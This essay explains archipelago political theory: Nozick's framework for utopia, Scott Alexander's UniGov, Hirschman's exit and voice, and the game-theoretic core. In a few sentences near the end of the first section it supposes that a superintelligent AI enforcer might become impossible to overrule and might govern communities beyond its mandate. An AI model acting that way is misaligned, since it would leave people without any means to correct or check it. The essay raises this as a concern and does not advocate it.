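# Self-governing communities with a guaranteed right to leave, enforced by an AI

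## What is an archipelago of communities, and what does its enforcer do?

In political theory, an archipelago is a world of many communities that each live by their own rules, under one enforcer that keeps the peace between them and guarantees that anyone may leave. The American philosopher Robert Nozick developed the philosophical version of the idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote the best-known popular version, the essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). Both imagined some kind of government as the enforcer, but other writers have proposed giving the job to a very capable AI.

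The islands are mostly a metaphor, although Alexander does imagine a real chain of undiscovered islands, with a free ship for any group large enough to settle there. Nozick left open whether the communities would have physical locations, and declined to guess what they would look like after a century or two.

### One law for people who disagree

People disagree about how to live. When one law covers everyone, some end up living by other people's ideals, and everyone has a reason to fight over whose ideals get into the law.

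Nozick argued that no single kind of society would be best for everyone. He listed three dozen people, among them Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Yogi Berra, Gandhi and Emma Goldman, and asked readers to describe the one society that would be best for all of them. They would have to say whether it would be a city or farmland, whether people would marry and how many spouses they could have at once, and whether there would be private property or religion. He found it incredible that one set of answers could be best for everybody, and even more incredible that anyone now knows enough to write it down. Nozick allowed that each person might have an objectively best life. His argument requires only that those lives differ too much for one kind of community to suit everyone.

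Much of Alexander's essay explains why the familiar liberal reply, that the law should let people live as they please so long as they harm nobody, is inadequate. On a strict reading of "harm", the law may object only to things like violence and theft. Few people want to stop there, because indirect harms are real too. More people smoke where there are cigarette billboards, for example, and when Alexander was on a diet, he knew he wouldn't resist the open box of donuts in the doctors' lounge, though he was free to. On a loose reading, indirect harms count, and the old disputes return. One side says that gay marriage will spread disease, the other says that religious schools will breed hate crimes, and each can cite a harm to justify a ban. Alexander complains that such arguments never end, so the more powerful group gets its way.

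An archipelago applies the liberal rule to whole communities. Dieters can start a town without donuts, devout people can start one without pornography, and people who want no regulation at all can start a third, and no group has to convince the others first. The scheme should protect pluralism, which here means the lasting existence of communities that live differently, and the ability to start new ones.

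### Communities, a right to leave, and someone to enforce it

The standard design has three parts. The communities are at the bottom, and they have self-rule, the power to make and change their own rules. Alexander gives each one a charter that sets out its ideals and its form of government, such as a direct democracy or an absolute monarchy.

The communities needn't be free internally. The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023) points out that Nozick, though a libertarian, did not require the communities within his free framework to be laissez-faire themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* gives the example of a group that agrees to tax itself heavily and live much as Scandinavians do, and adds that quite illiberal communities could form as well. The conditions are that nobody forces or tricks people into joining, and that members can leave if they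 want to.

The second condition is the right of exit, a member's enforceable claim to leave a community without anyone stopping or punishing them. An ordinary constitution protects people from their rulers with a long list of rights, but an archipelago relies mostly on this one. Strict rules are tolerable because the people under them chose them and may leave. The essay *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* treats exit as the core protection in Alexander's scheme and warns that without it, the same freedom to experiment would allow slavery and forced collectivization. That seems right, but relying on choice is difficult because it can be hard to say when someone has really consented. *The Archipelago*, a post on the blog Survey & Range, lists persuasion, seduction and power among the reasons.

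The design needs an enforcer, a body that upholds the common rules, because a community's own rulers can't be trusted to uphold a right to leave them. The world's roughly two hundred states have their own laws but no such enforcer. No authority above them can reliably prevent an invasion, and a person whose government seals the border has nobody to appeal to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests picturing Nozick's scheme as a federation, with the communities as states or provinces under a very limited central government.

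### The enforcer's three jobs

Accounts of the enforcer differ a good deal in the details. They share three jobs.

One of the enforcer's jobs is to stop communities from attacking each other. Nozick saw the central authority's major role as upholding the common rules, such as by preventing some communities from invading others and seizing their people or property. Alexander has every community pay towards a joint military for the same purpose. The enforcer has to be stronger than any community, and probably stronger than any likely alliance of them.

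Another of the enforcer's jobs is to stop communities from holding people against their will. This is more intrusive than stopping an invasion. An army crossing a border is easy to see, but a daughter locked in her room by her family is inside the community, under its rules and among its people. To help her, the enforcer must be able to reach her, or she must be able to reach it. Alexander's answer is an embassy close by. Someone must also decide when the right to leave applies. Nozick mentions members who agreed to stay and work in return for schooling the community paid for, members who are walking out on a family, and members about to be punished for a crime. He expected the principles to be complicated and didn't try to supply them.

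The enforcer also settles disputes between communities. Some will be about contracts or boundaries, and others about externalities, the effects of one community's conduct on people outside it. Alexander's example is a community whose carbon emissions threaten to wreck the others. In such cases the enforcer needs judgement as well as strength, because it has to decide what counts as harm. The problem that a loose reading of "harm" causes between neighbours can therefore recur between communities.

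Political philosophers call a government that does about this much a minimal state, or "night-watchman" state. It uses police, courts and an army, funded by taxes, to protect people against violence, theft and fraud and to enforce contracts. It doesn't redistribute wealth or try to make people virtuous.

Nozick held that his framework for utopia and the minimal state are the same thing. The fit is a little loose. A night-watchman protects each person's liberty and property directly, but under the framework people may join a community that takes away much of both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* reconciles the two by presuming that the framework enforces the minimal state's ordinary rights except where members have voluntarily given them up. It also notes that Nozick wasn't certain the framework would need a central authority at all. The political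 theorist Chandran Kukathas rejects the equation outright, according to the essay *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*

### Exit and voice

Most people now discuss this subject in terms that the economist Albert Hirschman introduced in his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He argued that people who are unhappy with a firm, a party or a state have two basic ways to respond. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change things by argument, protest or vote, which he called voice. A Tufts University summary, *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, adds that exit can improve the group left behind, because departures signal that something is wrong, and that voice is often more difficult and stressful than exit. It also notes that people who have neither are probably living under oppression.

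An archipelago relies on exit to protect dissenters. They can leave if they have somewhere to go, whereas using their voice to change the community would require winning over a large part of it. The anarchist writer Kevin Carson argues in *Exit and Voice* that it is a mistake to rely on exit alone. Workplaces, utilities and shared housing each have to run on a single policy, he says, and if the people there have no say in it, the owner decides and everyone else must submit or leave. Carson does not think that being able to choose among landlords makes people free.

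He is criticizing a group of right-wing exit schemes, and his objection only partly applies to Nozick's and Alexander's designs, which allow a community to be thoroughly democratic but don't require it. The enforcer guarantees the right to leave every community, but members have a say in how their community is run only if its founders chose to give them one.

Exit can also weaken voice. According to strategy+business' *Exit strategies*, Hirschman observed that rulers in Latin America had long encouraged their opponents to go into voluntary exile, which kept the critics safe but also rid the rulers of them. The same thing could happen in a badly run community in an archipelago if the members most able to reform it are the first to leave. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a study written around the fiftieth anniversary of Hirschman's book, argues that leaders should respond to discontent when members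 can leave easily or can't leave at all, but may not when leaving is possible but hard. Most real communities are somewhere in that middle range, because their members have houses, jobs and relatives there.

### The main versions

Writers have arrived at the idea, or at parts of it, several times. In order of date:

- Nozick (1974) described a framework within which people may found and join any voluntary community, and nobody may force a vision of the good life on anyone else.
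- Around 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who now calls for a global ban on superintelligence, proposed a "Sysop", an AI with absolute control that would enforce safety for all of humanity, as *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025) recounts.
- Kukathas, in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), defended a society of many associations that tolerate one another and that their members are free to leave.
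- Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who wrote as Mencius Moldbug, proposed Patchwork (2008), a world of many thousands of corporate mini-countries that, in a line Carson quotes, is "all 'exit,' no 'voice.'"
- Alexander (2014) put his communities under a united government, UniGov, which keeps the peace and gives a free ticket out to anyone who asks.
- The physicist Max Tegmark, in *Life 3.0* (2017), sketched a world where a superintelligent AI rules over sectors with different ways of life and people move between them as they like.

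These schemes differ in the role they give an enforcer. Yarvin's mini-countries are sovereign, meaning that each owner has the final say in their territory and answers to no higher authority there. Nobody above the owners can guarantee that residents may leave, so the promise of exit is only as reliable as each owner's reasons for keeping it. The Sysop proposal is nearly the opposite, because it was primarily about the enforcer. The name is short for system operator, the administrator with full rights over a shared computer.

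### The one institution nobody can leave

Someone who can't bear life in one community can move to another with different rules, but the enforcer will be the same. The enforcer's identity therefore matters more than the character of any single community, because members can leave a cruel community but would remain under a cruel enforcer wherever they moved. When customers or members have no exit, Hirschman writes in a passage quoted by strategy+business, voice is the only way they can react. An archipelago that puts most of its effort into guaranteeing exit may have given its members few ways to object to what the enforcer does.

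Nozick recognized this problem and asked how people would select the central authority, and what would ensure that it did its job and nothing more. He set the question aside, saying he had nothing special to add to the standard literature on federations, decentralization, and checks and balances. That was reasonable for a human government, because some of the remedies in that large literature work tolerably well. But they work on officials who grow old, who need soldiers and clerks to carry out their orders, and whom the public can vote out or overthrow.

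A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, might need none of those people. As an enforcer, it could perhaps watch every border at once and take no bribes, but it might also be impossible to overrule. Even if its builders gave it only the three jobs described above, it isn't obvious that it would protect the communities' self-rule rather than start governing them itself.

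## How does Nozick get from freedom to leave to a framework for many utopias?

Because people differ so much, Nozick asks in the last chapter of his book what a world would have to be like to be the best imaginable for each person living in it. He answers with a thought experiment about imaginary worlds that people are free to leave, then asks how much of it could apply to real people, who can't move to a better world just by imagining one.

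### Worlds that anyone may leave

Suppose you can create a world and its inhabitants by imagining them. Everyone you create has the same power. Anyone who would rather live elsewhere can imagine another world and move there, the people in that world can do the same, and so on. If most of the people you created leave, you can stay with the rest or leave too.

Nozick calls a world an "association" if all its rational inhabitants may leave it for any other association they can imagine. He calls a world that some rational inhabitants may not leave an "east-berlin", after the half of Berlin whose government built a wall to keep its people in.

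People might keep moving between associations forever. But an association might also be stable, meaning that everyone is free to leave and nobody wants to. Its members can't think of any alternative that they would prefer and that they believe would last. Whether it would last matters because anyone can imagine a world full of people who serve them, which would fail because those people would leave.

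Exploiters do badly under these rules, so nobody has to forbid tyranny. If you imagine a world in which you are an absolute monarch living off everybody else, your subjects would be better off in the same world without you, so they will imagine that world and move there, leaving you alone. The same happens to a ruling class of two or two hundred. Nozick's general condition is that an association is stable only if there is no smaller group of its members who would all be better off in an association of their own.

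The definition of a stable world is circular, since it compares each world only with other stable ones. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, considers this harmless because we can check whether a rival world is stable, and then check its rivals in turn. But this doesn't always give a single answer. Suppose someone in world X would rather be in Y, and someone in Y would rather be in X. The definition then allows X to be stable and Y unstable, or the reverse.

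### When someone can always make a better offer

Nozick notes that his condition is closely related to the core, an idea in game theory. A group "blocks" a proposed division of goods if its members could go off on their own and all do better. The core consists of the divisions that no group blocks.

For example, suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each produce nothing alone, any two of them produce 10, and all three produce 18. If they share equally, they get 6 each. No pair will leave, because 10 isn't enough to give both people more than 6. Some unequal splits are also stable. Ann could take 8 and leave 5 each for the others, who would make exactly 10 without her. If she took 9, the other two would have 9 between them and would do better to leave.

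Now suppose that the three together produce only 12. If they share equally, they get 4 each, so Ann and Ben leave and take 5 each. Cal, left with nothing, offers Ben 6 to switch partners and keeps 4. Ann, now left out, offers Cal 5. This can go on forever because no way of splitting the 12 would keep every pair from leaving. A pair will stay only if their shares add up to at least 10. There are three possible pairs and each person belongs to two of them, so the three shares must add up to at least 15, but the group has only 12.

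In the 1960s, Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley found a general test for whether a core is empty. As *Core stability in cooperative games* explains, the core is not empty exactly when the game is "balanced", which roughly means that people can't produce more by dividing their time among smaller groups than by all working together. If Ann, Ben and Cal each split their time equally between their two possible pairs, each of the three pairs would make 5, half its full-time output, for a total of 15. Their core is empty unless all three working together can make at least 15.

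Platt (2008), in *Spoilers, Blocking Coalitions, and the Core*, points out that this kind of stability assumes a blocking group will leave regardless of what happens to everyone else, and that the others sometimes have a reason to prevent the group from forming. When Ann and Ben are about to leave, for example, Cal would gain by stopping them. Nozick's associations by definition cannot stop anyone from leaving, but real communities can.

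### What each person can get

Nozick next asks what terms a person could expect. When the others in my world consider leaving it without me, they face the same decision as an association that is considering whether to let me in. In both cases they have to work out whether they are better off with me. If U stands for how much the association values an outcome, it will admit me only if

U(admitting me) ≥ U(excluding me),

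or in other words, if what its members gain from my presence is at least as much as what they give up to get me.

So nobody will give me more than I'm worth to them, but I don't have to accept less. If one association offers me less, another that values me equally can offer a little more and still benefit from having me. Associations can't collude to limit what I receive, because I can always imagine another one that would offer more. Nozick concludes that in a stable association each person receives their marginal contribution, meaning the difference their presence makes. Economists describe pay in a competitive labour market in the same way, and he welcomed the chance to use their theory.

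The conclusion is doubtful for small groups. When Ann, Ben and Cal make 18 together, each adds 8 to the 10 that the other two could make, but giving all three of them 8 would take 24. In a large competitive market, where adding or removing one person hardly changes anything, what each person adds can sum to the total. Nozick called his arguments "intuitive and overly simple", and warned that his model was more complicated than the ones economists had studied, so their theorems about the core wouldn't carry over directly.

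Nozick also allowed for people who don't want to live by the market. If everyone in a world believes in equal shares, they can share equally, and a dissenter will move to a world of like-minded people. Everyone in a world must agree on its principle, but Nozick conceded that some worlds might agree on an atrocious one.

A bigger gap, which Nozick admitted, is that he never showed that stable worlds exist. Everyone will look for the companions who value them most, and there may be no group whose members all value one another more than any outsiders would. People might also keep moving forever. In Nozick's example, a community of n people produces n² units of benefit. Ten people who share equally get 10 each and twenty get 20 each, so everyone keeps leaving for somewhere bigger.

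Nozick thought the prospects were better than this suggests, because a newcomer can gain far more from a community than the others give up, as with good company. People who care about what they get, and not only about how highly others value them, will prefer living among varied and talented equals to being indispensable to a crowd of inferiors. "No one will choose to be a queen bee," he wrote. This argument makes stable associations more plausible but doesn't prove that any exist.

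### The ban on contented slaves

You could easily cheat in this model by imagining people whose greatest wish is to be slaves in your world. They would be free to leave but would never choose another world, so yours would be stable.

Nozick's ban on this has a logical form and a causal form. Under the logical form, you may not describe a world so that it logically follows that its inhabitants most want to live there, or that they most want to live with a certain kind of person and do whatever he says. But if you knew a good theory of psychological conditioning, you could get around this without mentioning anyone's wants, by giving your creations an upbringing that turns people into willing servants. Nozick therefore adds the causal form, under which you may not describe people and their world in a way that you know will cause them to have such wants. He limits this to what you know because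 you can't exploit an effect that you're unaware of.

Nozick regarded all this as a technical repair whose details were unlikely to be interesting in themselves, but it seems more important than that, because the freedom to leave does little for people if someone else has arranged for them never to want to. Bader points out that if the only test is whether people prefer the community they are in, brainwashing the unhappy members would produce a utopia just as surely as letting them go. Yet parents, schools and churches shape what people want all the time, usually without meaning to exploit anybody, and no enforcer could forbid all such influence.

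### From imagined worlds to real communities

In the real world, the nearest thing to the model is a wide range of communities that people can enter if the members will have them, leave if they wish, and shape as they like. Nozick calls this arrangement the framework. He lists four ways in which it differs from the model:

- People can't create the companions they want, so a community that would suit someone perfectly may never find enough members.
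- Communities get in each other's way, and so need defence and some means of settling disputes. In the model, one world affects another only by drawing people away from it.
- It costs something to find out what other communities are like, and to travel and move to them.
- Some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives so that they won't leave.

The shortage of companions may do more damage than it seems. The endless round of offers happens only because there are just three people. In the model, Cal could imagine a new partner when Ann and Ben left. Everyone could then live in pairs on 5 each, and nobody could find a better arrangement that would last.

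The cost of moving also damages the argument. In the model, people stay in a community because they can't think of a better one. Real people may stay in a community they dislike because they can't afford to leave. Bader concludes that a community's stability shows it to be a utopia for its members only if nobody forces them to stay and moving costs them nothing, a standard no real community meets.

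Nozick saw that he couldn't simply tell people to copy the model as closely as possible. When some of an ideal's conditions can't be met, meeting the rest can make things worse, and he allowed that it might be better to break some of those on purpose. He therefore gave separate arguments for the framework, which he said would support it but not prove it.

### Why have many communities?

One of Nozick's arguments is that people differ too much for one kind of society to suit them all. His examples include Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Taylor. Under the framework, the number of communities will still be limited, and few people will find one that fits them exactly. But more people can get close to the life they want than if there were only one kind of community.

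Another argument is that good things conflict. A community can't offer both perfect security and constant adventure, for instance. Even people who value the same things will disagree about how much of one to give up for another, so a range of communities with different mixes is useful. Nozick joked that his opponents would call this the smorgasbord conception of utopia and would prefer a town with one restaurant and one dish on the menu.

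Nozick's most original argument is addressed to people who still think that one kind of society is best for everybody. He supposes that they are right and asks how anyone would find out what that society is. One method is a design device, in which some people work out what the best society would be and then build it. He thinks that human beings and their relationships are far too complicated for this to work. He asks readers to picture a group of cavemen planning the best possible society for all time, and to consider whether the reasons we might smile at them also apply to us.

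The alternative is a filter device, which starts with many candidates and removes the bad ones. You can run a filter without knowing what the best result looks like, as long as you can recognize some of what you don't want. Under the framework, people do the filtering themselves by trying out communities and leaving or changing the ones they don't like. Some communities will empty, some will split, and others will do well enough that people elsewhere copy them. Design still has a place, because anyone with a plan may found a community on it and try to attract members.

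Nozick expected the filter and the candidate communities to improve each other. As communities get better, people become choosier and abandon arrangements they once thought were the best available, and founders have better examples to build on. He also saw an advantage over biological evolution, in which a species can't easily bring back a mutation it lost long ago. Because people keep records, they can retry a failed kind of community when conditions change.

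According to Bader, this is a reply to people who believe in a single best society, though commentators often take it to be Nozick's main argument. It is a good reply, because even someone who is sure there is one right way to live should want to see the alternatives tried, unless they are also sure they already know which way is right.

The filter selects for communities that people don't leave, but a community can keep its members by making it hard to leave as well as by treating them well. The filter also needs a steady supply of new ideas, which the framework doesn't guarantee. Nozick said that people would be free to stagnate. Bader suggests that if they are too reluctant to experiment, a larger state that paid them to do it might find good communities faster. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick seems to assume that people will join communities of others like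 themselves, so that the variety lies between communities and not within them. The encyclopedia finds this puzzling and says that his argument doesn't need it.

### What the central authority may do

Nozick gave his central authority the three jobs described earlier, but he didn't specify its form and thought it better not to fix one permanently. Different parts of a country might try slightly different frameworks and learn from each other. He also didn't expect politics to disappear, because he didn't believe any set of principles could be clear and complete enough to settle every case.

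The only feature of the framework that Nozick would make permanent is that it is voluntary. Individuals may still bind themselves as tightly as they like, and he thought a free system would even allow people to sell themselves into slavery. If everyone did so, he remarked, the voluntary framework would stop operating until the next generation came of age.

But that next generation didn't choose the community it grew up in. Nozick says that children present even harder problems than adults who leave with debts or duties. He says someone must ensure that children know what alternatives the world contains, but he doesn't resolve what should happen when their community objects. A strict community might think it vital that its young people never learn of a community a hundred miles away that allows great sexual freedom. If the authority sides with the parents, the children may never know that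 they have a choice, but if it informs the children, it interferes in how the community brings up its young, which the community may regard as the most important thing it does.

Nozick thinks it's reasonable to tell a stranger who dislikes a community not to join, but much harsher to tell someone who has spent a lifetime there and has friends there to leave when the community changes. He suggests a contract. When people join, they can require the community to compensate them if it later departs from agreed rules, and they can use the money to move. This would help adults who foresee the change and have enough bargaining power to insist on the clause, but not people who were born there.

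Nozick also has to explain why a community may impose rules that a nation may not. He thinks a kibbutz, one of Israel's collective settlements, may require all its members to share their income, but that a state is wrong to redistribute income between its citizens. First, Nozick argues, people in a face-to-face community can't avoid conduct that offends them, whereas in a nation they only know that it is going on somewhere. Second, a community's members may jointly own its land, which entitles them to set the rules there, while citizens don't jointly own their country.

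The legal scholar Barbara Fried attacked the first of these reasons. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Utopia In ASU* reports that she asked what would happen if the nightly news began showing features on polygamists in Utah. Distant conduct might then offend a whole nation, and on Nozick's logic the majority could ban it. Mark Friedman, who wrote the post, replies that a community's purpose matters, not whether anyone takes offence. Monks who have vowed silence may expel a member who plays loud music all night, because he prevents them from living the way they came there to live.

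The reply works well for monks, who joined for a purpose and knew the rules, but less well for an ordinary village that nobody founded for a purpose. Nozick asked whether village voters could ban nudity on the public street and, if so, whether they could also require everyone to wear a badge proving that they had given to the poor. He said he couldn't see his way through the question and left it unresolved.

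Friedman adds that small communities may be strict because leaving them is easy and there are plenty of others. Nozick's argument doesn't depend on there being alternatives, and his framework guarantees only permission to leave, not somewhere else to go. He considered a world where nearly everyone wants to live communally, so that no other kind of community can survive. A person who hates sharing would then have to conform. Nozick says that nobody has violated that person's rights, because other people don't have to help make nonconformity possible.

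### Utopians who want everyone to join

Nozick sorts utopians into three kinds. Existential utopians want their preferred kind of community to exist, so that those who like it can live there. Missionary utopians hope that everyone will come to live that way, but will only use persuasion. Imperialistic utopians are willing to force everyone to live that way.

Nozick expects existential utopians to support the framework wholeheartedly, and missionaries to support it with less enthusiasm for the variety it permits. He expects imperialists to oppose it as long as anyone disagrees with them, and dismisses them with a joke that you can't satisfy everybody, especially if some people will be dissatisfied "unless not everybody is satisfied."

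Nozick suspected that the temptation to use force comes from a shortage of volunteers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a short 1978 essay in which he tried to estimate how many people would choose socialism if they had a fair choice. He used Israel as the test because people there could choose whether to join a kibbutz, and both options were reasonably attractive. About six percent of adults had joined.

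Nozick wanted this chapter to stand without the theory of individual rights in the rest of the book, so that readers who rejected that theory could still accept his utopia. But it seems that the enforcer must stop imperialists because coercing people is wrong, and that is a claim about rights. The magazine *Reason* made this objection in its review of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, noting that the argument counts only non-coercive utopians.

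The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a reply based on our ignorance rather than on morality. Nobody knows enough about the good life to be entitled to much confidence, so sensible utopians will want to see many experiments, and conquest would end them. The encyclopedia then considers the objection that a contest with no rules would be even more informative, since it would also show which communities can defend themselves. It answers that the framework does test this, because peaceful communities have to learn how to cooperate against the imperialists. The argument is ingenious, but it gives a confident imperialist no reason to stop, because someone who is certain of the truth has no use for further experiments.

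Bader's better answer is that if utopia must be the best world for each of its members, it can satisfy only wishes that could all come true together. Everyone's wishes about their own community could, at least in principle, but wishes about how other people live could not, because two imperialists with different creeds can't both get their way. The enforcer can therefore ignore such wishes without judging them morally. It also doesn't have to ban imperialist communities, whose members may live by their own creed and even hope for conquest, as long as they don't attempt it.

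This rescues the argument, but Bader concedes that people also have preferences about the framework itself, and that the framework can't satisfy all of those. An early critic, Fowler (1980), wrote in *Stability and Utopia* that the good parts of Nozick's theory weren't new and the new parts weren't good. Bader quotes his complaint that the communities see the minimal state as "forcing its ideals on them." Bader thinks Fowler wrongly took Nozick to be outlawing imperialist communities, but he agrees with this complaint. People can choose their community but not the framework around it, and any framework would impose something on those who wanted a different one. Bader claims only that the minimal state leaves everyone free to live in the community they like best.

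### Is the framework really the minimal state?

At the end of the chapter, Nozick equates the framework with the minimal state. He had already argued from individual rights that no larger state is legitimate, and he says that his separate argument about utopia also leads to the minimal state.

Bader reconstructs the strongest case for treating the minimal state as the framework for utopias. Any state that does more than the minimum will impose some rule that somebody's ideal community would break. The minimal state is therefore the most extensive state compatible with every utopia. Even someone who wants a larger state should agree that it would have nothing to do beyond what a minimal state does once everyone lived in the community they liked best.

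He then shows that this rules out larger states, but not smaller ones or having no state at all. It requires the enforcer to protect people's assets but doesn't specify who owns what. It doesn't even prohibit killing, because if someone murdered all of a community's dissatisfied members, the survivors would all want to stay and the community would be perfectly stable.

The two arguments conflict over contracts. Suppose a woman agrees to stay in a community for ten years and wants to leave after three. Under Nozick's theory of rights, the community may hold her to the agreement, and this isn't coercion because she consented to it. Under the argument about utopia, the enforcer ought to let her out, because the community is no longer the best one for her. The same conflict arises for a member who owes work in return for schooling, one of the cases Nozick left open.

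Bader suggests that the most charitable reading is that the chapter gives extra support to the rest of the book and isn't an independent argument. Nozick's theory of rights can then fill the gaps, because it forbids murder and brainwashing whether or not the survivors are content. This seems right, but it means the chapter offers much less to readers who don't accept that theory, the same readers Nozick hoped the chapter would persuade.

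Chandran Kukathas rejects the equation for a different reason. In *E pluribus plurum* (2012), he argues that the utopia Nozick describes is possible only without a state. *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* reports one of his objections, that a state has to collect taxes, which could destroy communities that produce little surplus, such as a settlement of contemplatives who grow just enough to eat. He also objects that a state that guarantees exit has to decide how easy exit should be. And since a state has its own interests and the force to pursue them, Kukathas doubts that it would stay in the background, writing that "the state will never be merely a framework."

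Friedman, who also wrote that post, replies that Nozick was describing an ideal. Nozick had argued earlier in the book that well-behaved people without a government would end up with a minimal state through voluntary deals with protection companies. If so, the bad record of actual states doesn't refute him, any more than unjust behaviour refutes the command to be just. Friedman adds that he knows of no place where anarchy now keeps order and protects people's rights.

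This is a fair answer to the complaint about how states tend to behave if the question is only whether the ideal is coherent, but a poor one for anyone who wants to build the framework. It also doesn't address the question about exit, because even a perfectly honest minimal state would have to decide what counts as being free to leave. It might only have to stop communities from physically confining people, or it might also have to tell people what lies outside, pay their fare, and make the community return their savings.

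Bader points out that people can be stuck in a community they would like to leave because moving is expensive, because they are mistaken about the alternatives, because they lack the willpower, or because nobody will go unless others go too. If the enforcer exists to help people reach the communities that suit them, it's hard to see why it should stop communities from locking people in but ignore these other obstacles. A larger state that made moving cheaper might bring more people closer to their utopia.

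The same reasoning could even justify forcing someone to stay. Suppose a community's only doctor wants to leave, and the community will collapse without her. Forcing her to stay would disappoint one person and let everyone else keep the life they prefer, so an enforcer that aimed only to have as many people as possible live in their ideal community might stop her from leaving. Nozick's theory of rights forbids this unless she had agreed to stay, but his argument about utopia gives an enforcer no clear reason to let her go.

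## How much does the enforcer do in Scott Alexander's Archipelago?

Nozick left his central authority mostly undesigned, but forty years later Scott Alexander described one in detail in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, published on his blog Slate Star Codex in June 2014. The enforcer is a united government called UniGov. Alexander writes that it "does very very little," though he gives it at least nine powers.

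### A peace treaty between ways of life

Alexander starts from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who argued that people without a ruler would be at war with one another. Alexander says a ruler stops the killing but gives people a new way to fight. Catholics who may no longer kill Protestants can try to get Protestantism banned. He sees liberalism as a further peace treaty, under which the government also forbids people to use the law to suppress each other.

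The treaty needs a neutral rule. Basing it on the Bible or Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* would let one side judge the other. Freedom of religion works because Catholics and Protestants can both live under it without settling who is right. The harm principle was meant to work the same way, but a strict reading doesn't cover cultural harms and a loose one restarts the fighting.

Alexander thinks both left and right have reason to favour the loose reading. If some media turned out to lead men to mistreat women, the left would have a case for banning those media. If close-knit religious communities turned out to make people more trusting and less violent, conservatives would have a similar case against whatever weakens those communities. He also counts social pressure as a violation of liberalism. In the most anti-gay parts of the United States, he says, neighbours do far more harm than the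 law. A neutral law can do little about neighbours' disapproval, but people can escape it by moving away.

Alexander describes a system of separate communities as liberalism applied to whole communities instead of individuals, so that a sexually free community and a chaste one live side by side as two individuals would now. He thought libertarians and conservatives could each see their own utopia in it, and that the left should too, because people who can leave can use the threat of leaving against their oppressors. For example, factory owners who lose all their workers to a communally owned factory nearby will probably let their next workers unionize.

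### UniGov's powers, in order

In the story, a wizard reveals the islands and hands out the ships. He doesn't want to rule, but reluctantly helps to start a government. Its powers arrive in this order:

1. It bans war. The joint military's only job is to defeat invaders.
2. It stops externalities such as carbon emissions, if necessary by sending in the military, which now has a second job.
3. It keeps out unwanted media and goods. Nobody may broadcast objectifying media at a community that avoids them, or bring televisions to people who have given up modern technology.
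4. It guarantees free departure, and pays the fare.
5. It enforces "pretty strict laws" on raising children.
6. It teaches every child a compulsory class.
7. It rules a capital, a neutral place that admits anyone who wants to come.
8. It gives a ship to any group with enough support to settle uninhabited land.
9. It taxes people who move in order to escape costs.

The tax is aimed at families who move to a community with excellent schools and high taxes, educate their children there, and then return to a low-tax community. Alexander first suggests that UniGov could charge these families extra after they leave and send the money to the community they left. But this could make a lesbian subsidize the Christian community that oppressed her, so he suggests that perhaps UniGov should keep the money and use the tax only as a deterrent.

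Alexander arguably adds a tenth power much later, in a long parenthesis about racial separatists, where he introduces taxes that move money from richer communities to poorer ones.

### The daughter who wants to leave

In Alexander's main example, a group of conservative Christians found a community, pray together and are happy, but one couple's daughter is an atheist and a lesbian. As soon as she wants to leave, she can ask for a ticket at a nearby UniGov embassy, and the next day she is on her way to a lesbian separatist community on another island. If anyone tries to stop her reaching the embassy, threatens her family or applies the slightest coercion, "UniGov burns their city and salts their field."

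The punishment is presumably a joke, but the standard seems serious and is very demanding. A father might tell his daughter that he'll never speak to her again if she leaves. UniGov would have to decide whether that is coercion or just his choice about whom to talk to.

Alexander says that the ticket out is "not nearly enough". A child may be too young to know that she can leave, or may have been taught that she is evil or that leaving would betray her family. The child-rearing laws and the class are meant to address this. In the class, a UniGov representative tells every child about the other communities, starting with the capital and ending with the offer of a ship. The representative also gives them a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world" and explains where to go if they want to leave.

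The class conflicts with the rule about media. Each community decides how much contact it has with the outside, and nobody may force more on it, but UniGov requires every community to let a teacher speak to all its children. Alexander could hardly do without this exception, because a community may be an absolute monarchy, and its monarch could use the media rule to shut out all news of other places, with UniGov's military enforcing the ban. The class might then be the only way for a child to find out that she could leave.

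Nozick saw this conflict between strict communities and their children and left it unresolved. Alexander resolves it in favour of the children, but UniGov then has to decide what counts as brainwashing. Christian parents and a UniGov teacher may disagree about whether a basic view of the world includes evolution, and separate communities were supposed to make it unnecessary to settle such disagreements.

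### Is that "very very little"?

Alexander says that, apart from its role in matters of children and taxes, UniGov only prevents communities from using force against each other. He calls it the perfect night-watchman state. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* describes an even smaller UniGov, with a "very narrow mandate" to make every society respect the right of exit.

A night-watchman state would stop an invasion and free a captive daughter. It could probably act on pollution, since polluting somebody's land damages their property, but it would still have to decide how much carbon each community may emit. It would also protect children from violence, which covers some of the child-rearing laws.

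The enforcer's other powers go beyond those of a night-watchman state, which only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. An objectifying film is none of these, so dealing with one is outside that role. So are teaching classes, running a city for people with nowhere else to go, buying tickets and ships, and evening out wealth between communities.

The tax on movers is the oddest of them, because the body that guarantees free movement would be charging people for moving. It would also have to judge motives, since a family that leaves for its faith may enjoy the lower taxes just as much as one that leaves for the money. Nozick's approach could be simpler. A community could require parents to agree, when they join, to repay the cost of schooling if they leave early. The enforcer would then only be enforcing a contract, and the debt would fall on the parents who signed it, not on their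 children.

The media rule is better than it looks, because UniGov never has to decide whether a broadcast is harmful. The receiving community can refuse it, which avoids an endless argument about harm. But the community makes that choice, not the individual, so someone in the anti-technology settlement who wants a television has to emigrate to get one.

So "very very little" is about right for a contented adult without children, who pays her taxes and may never meet an official. It is wrong for parents and for the rulers of communities, who live with a government that has an army, embassies that children can reach, a teacher for every class and a say in how parents raise their children.

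Most of the enforcer's extra powers are meant to make the right to leave usable in practice. Nozick's framework gives people permission to leave. Alexander also wants them to know that they can leave, to be able to afford the journey, and to have somewhere to go. Each of these requires an enforcer with more power.

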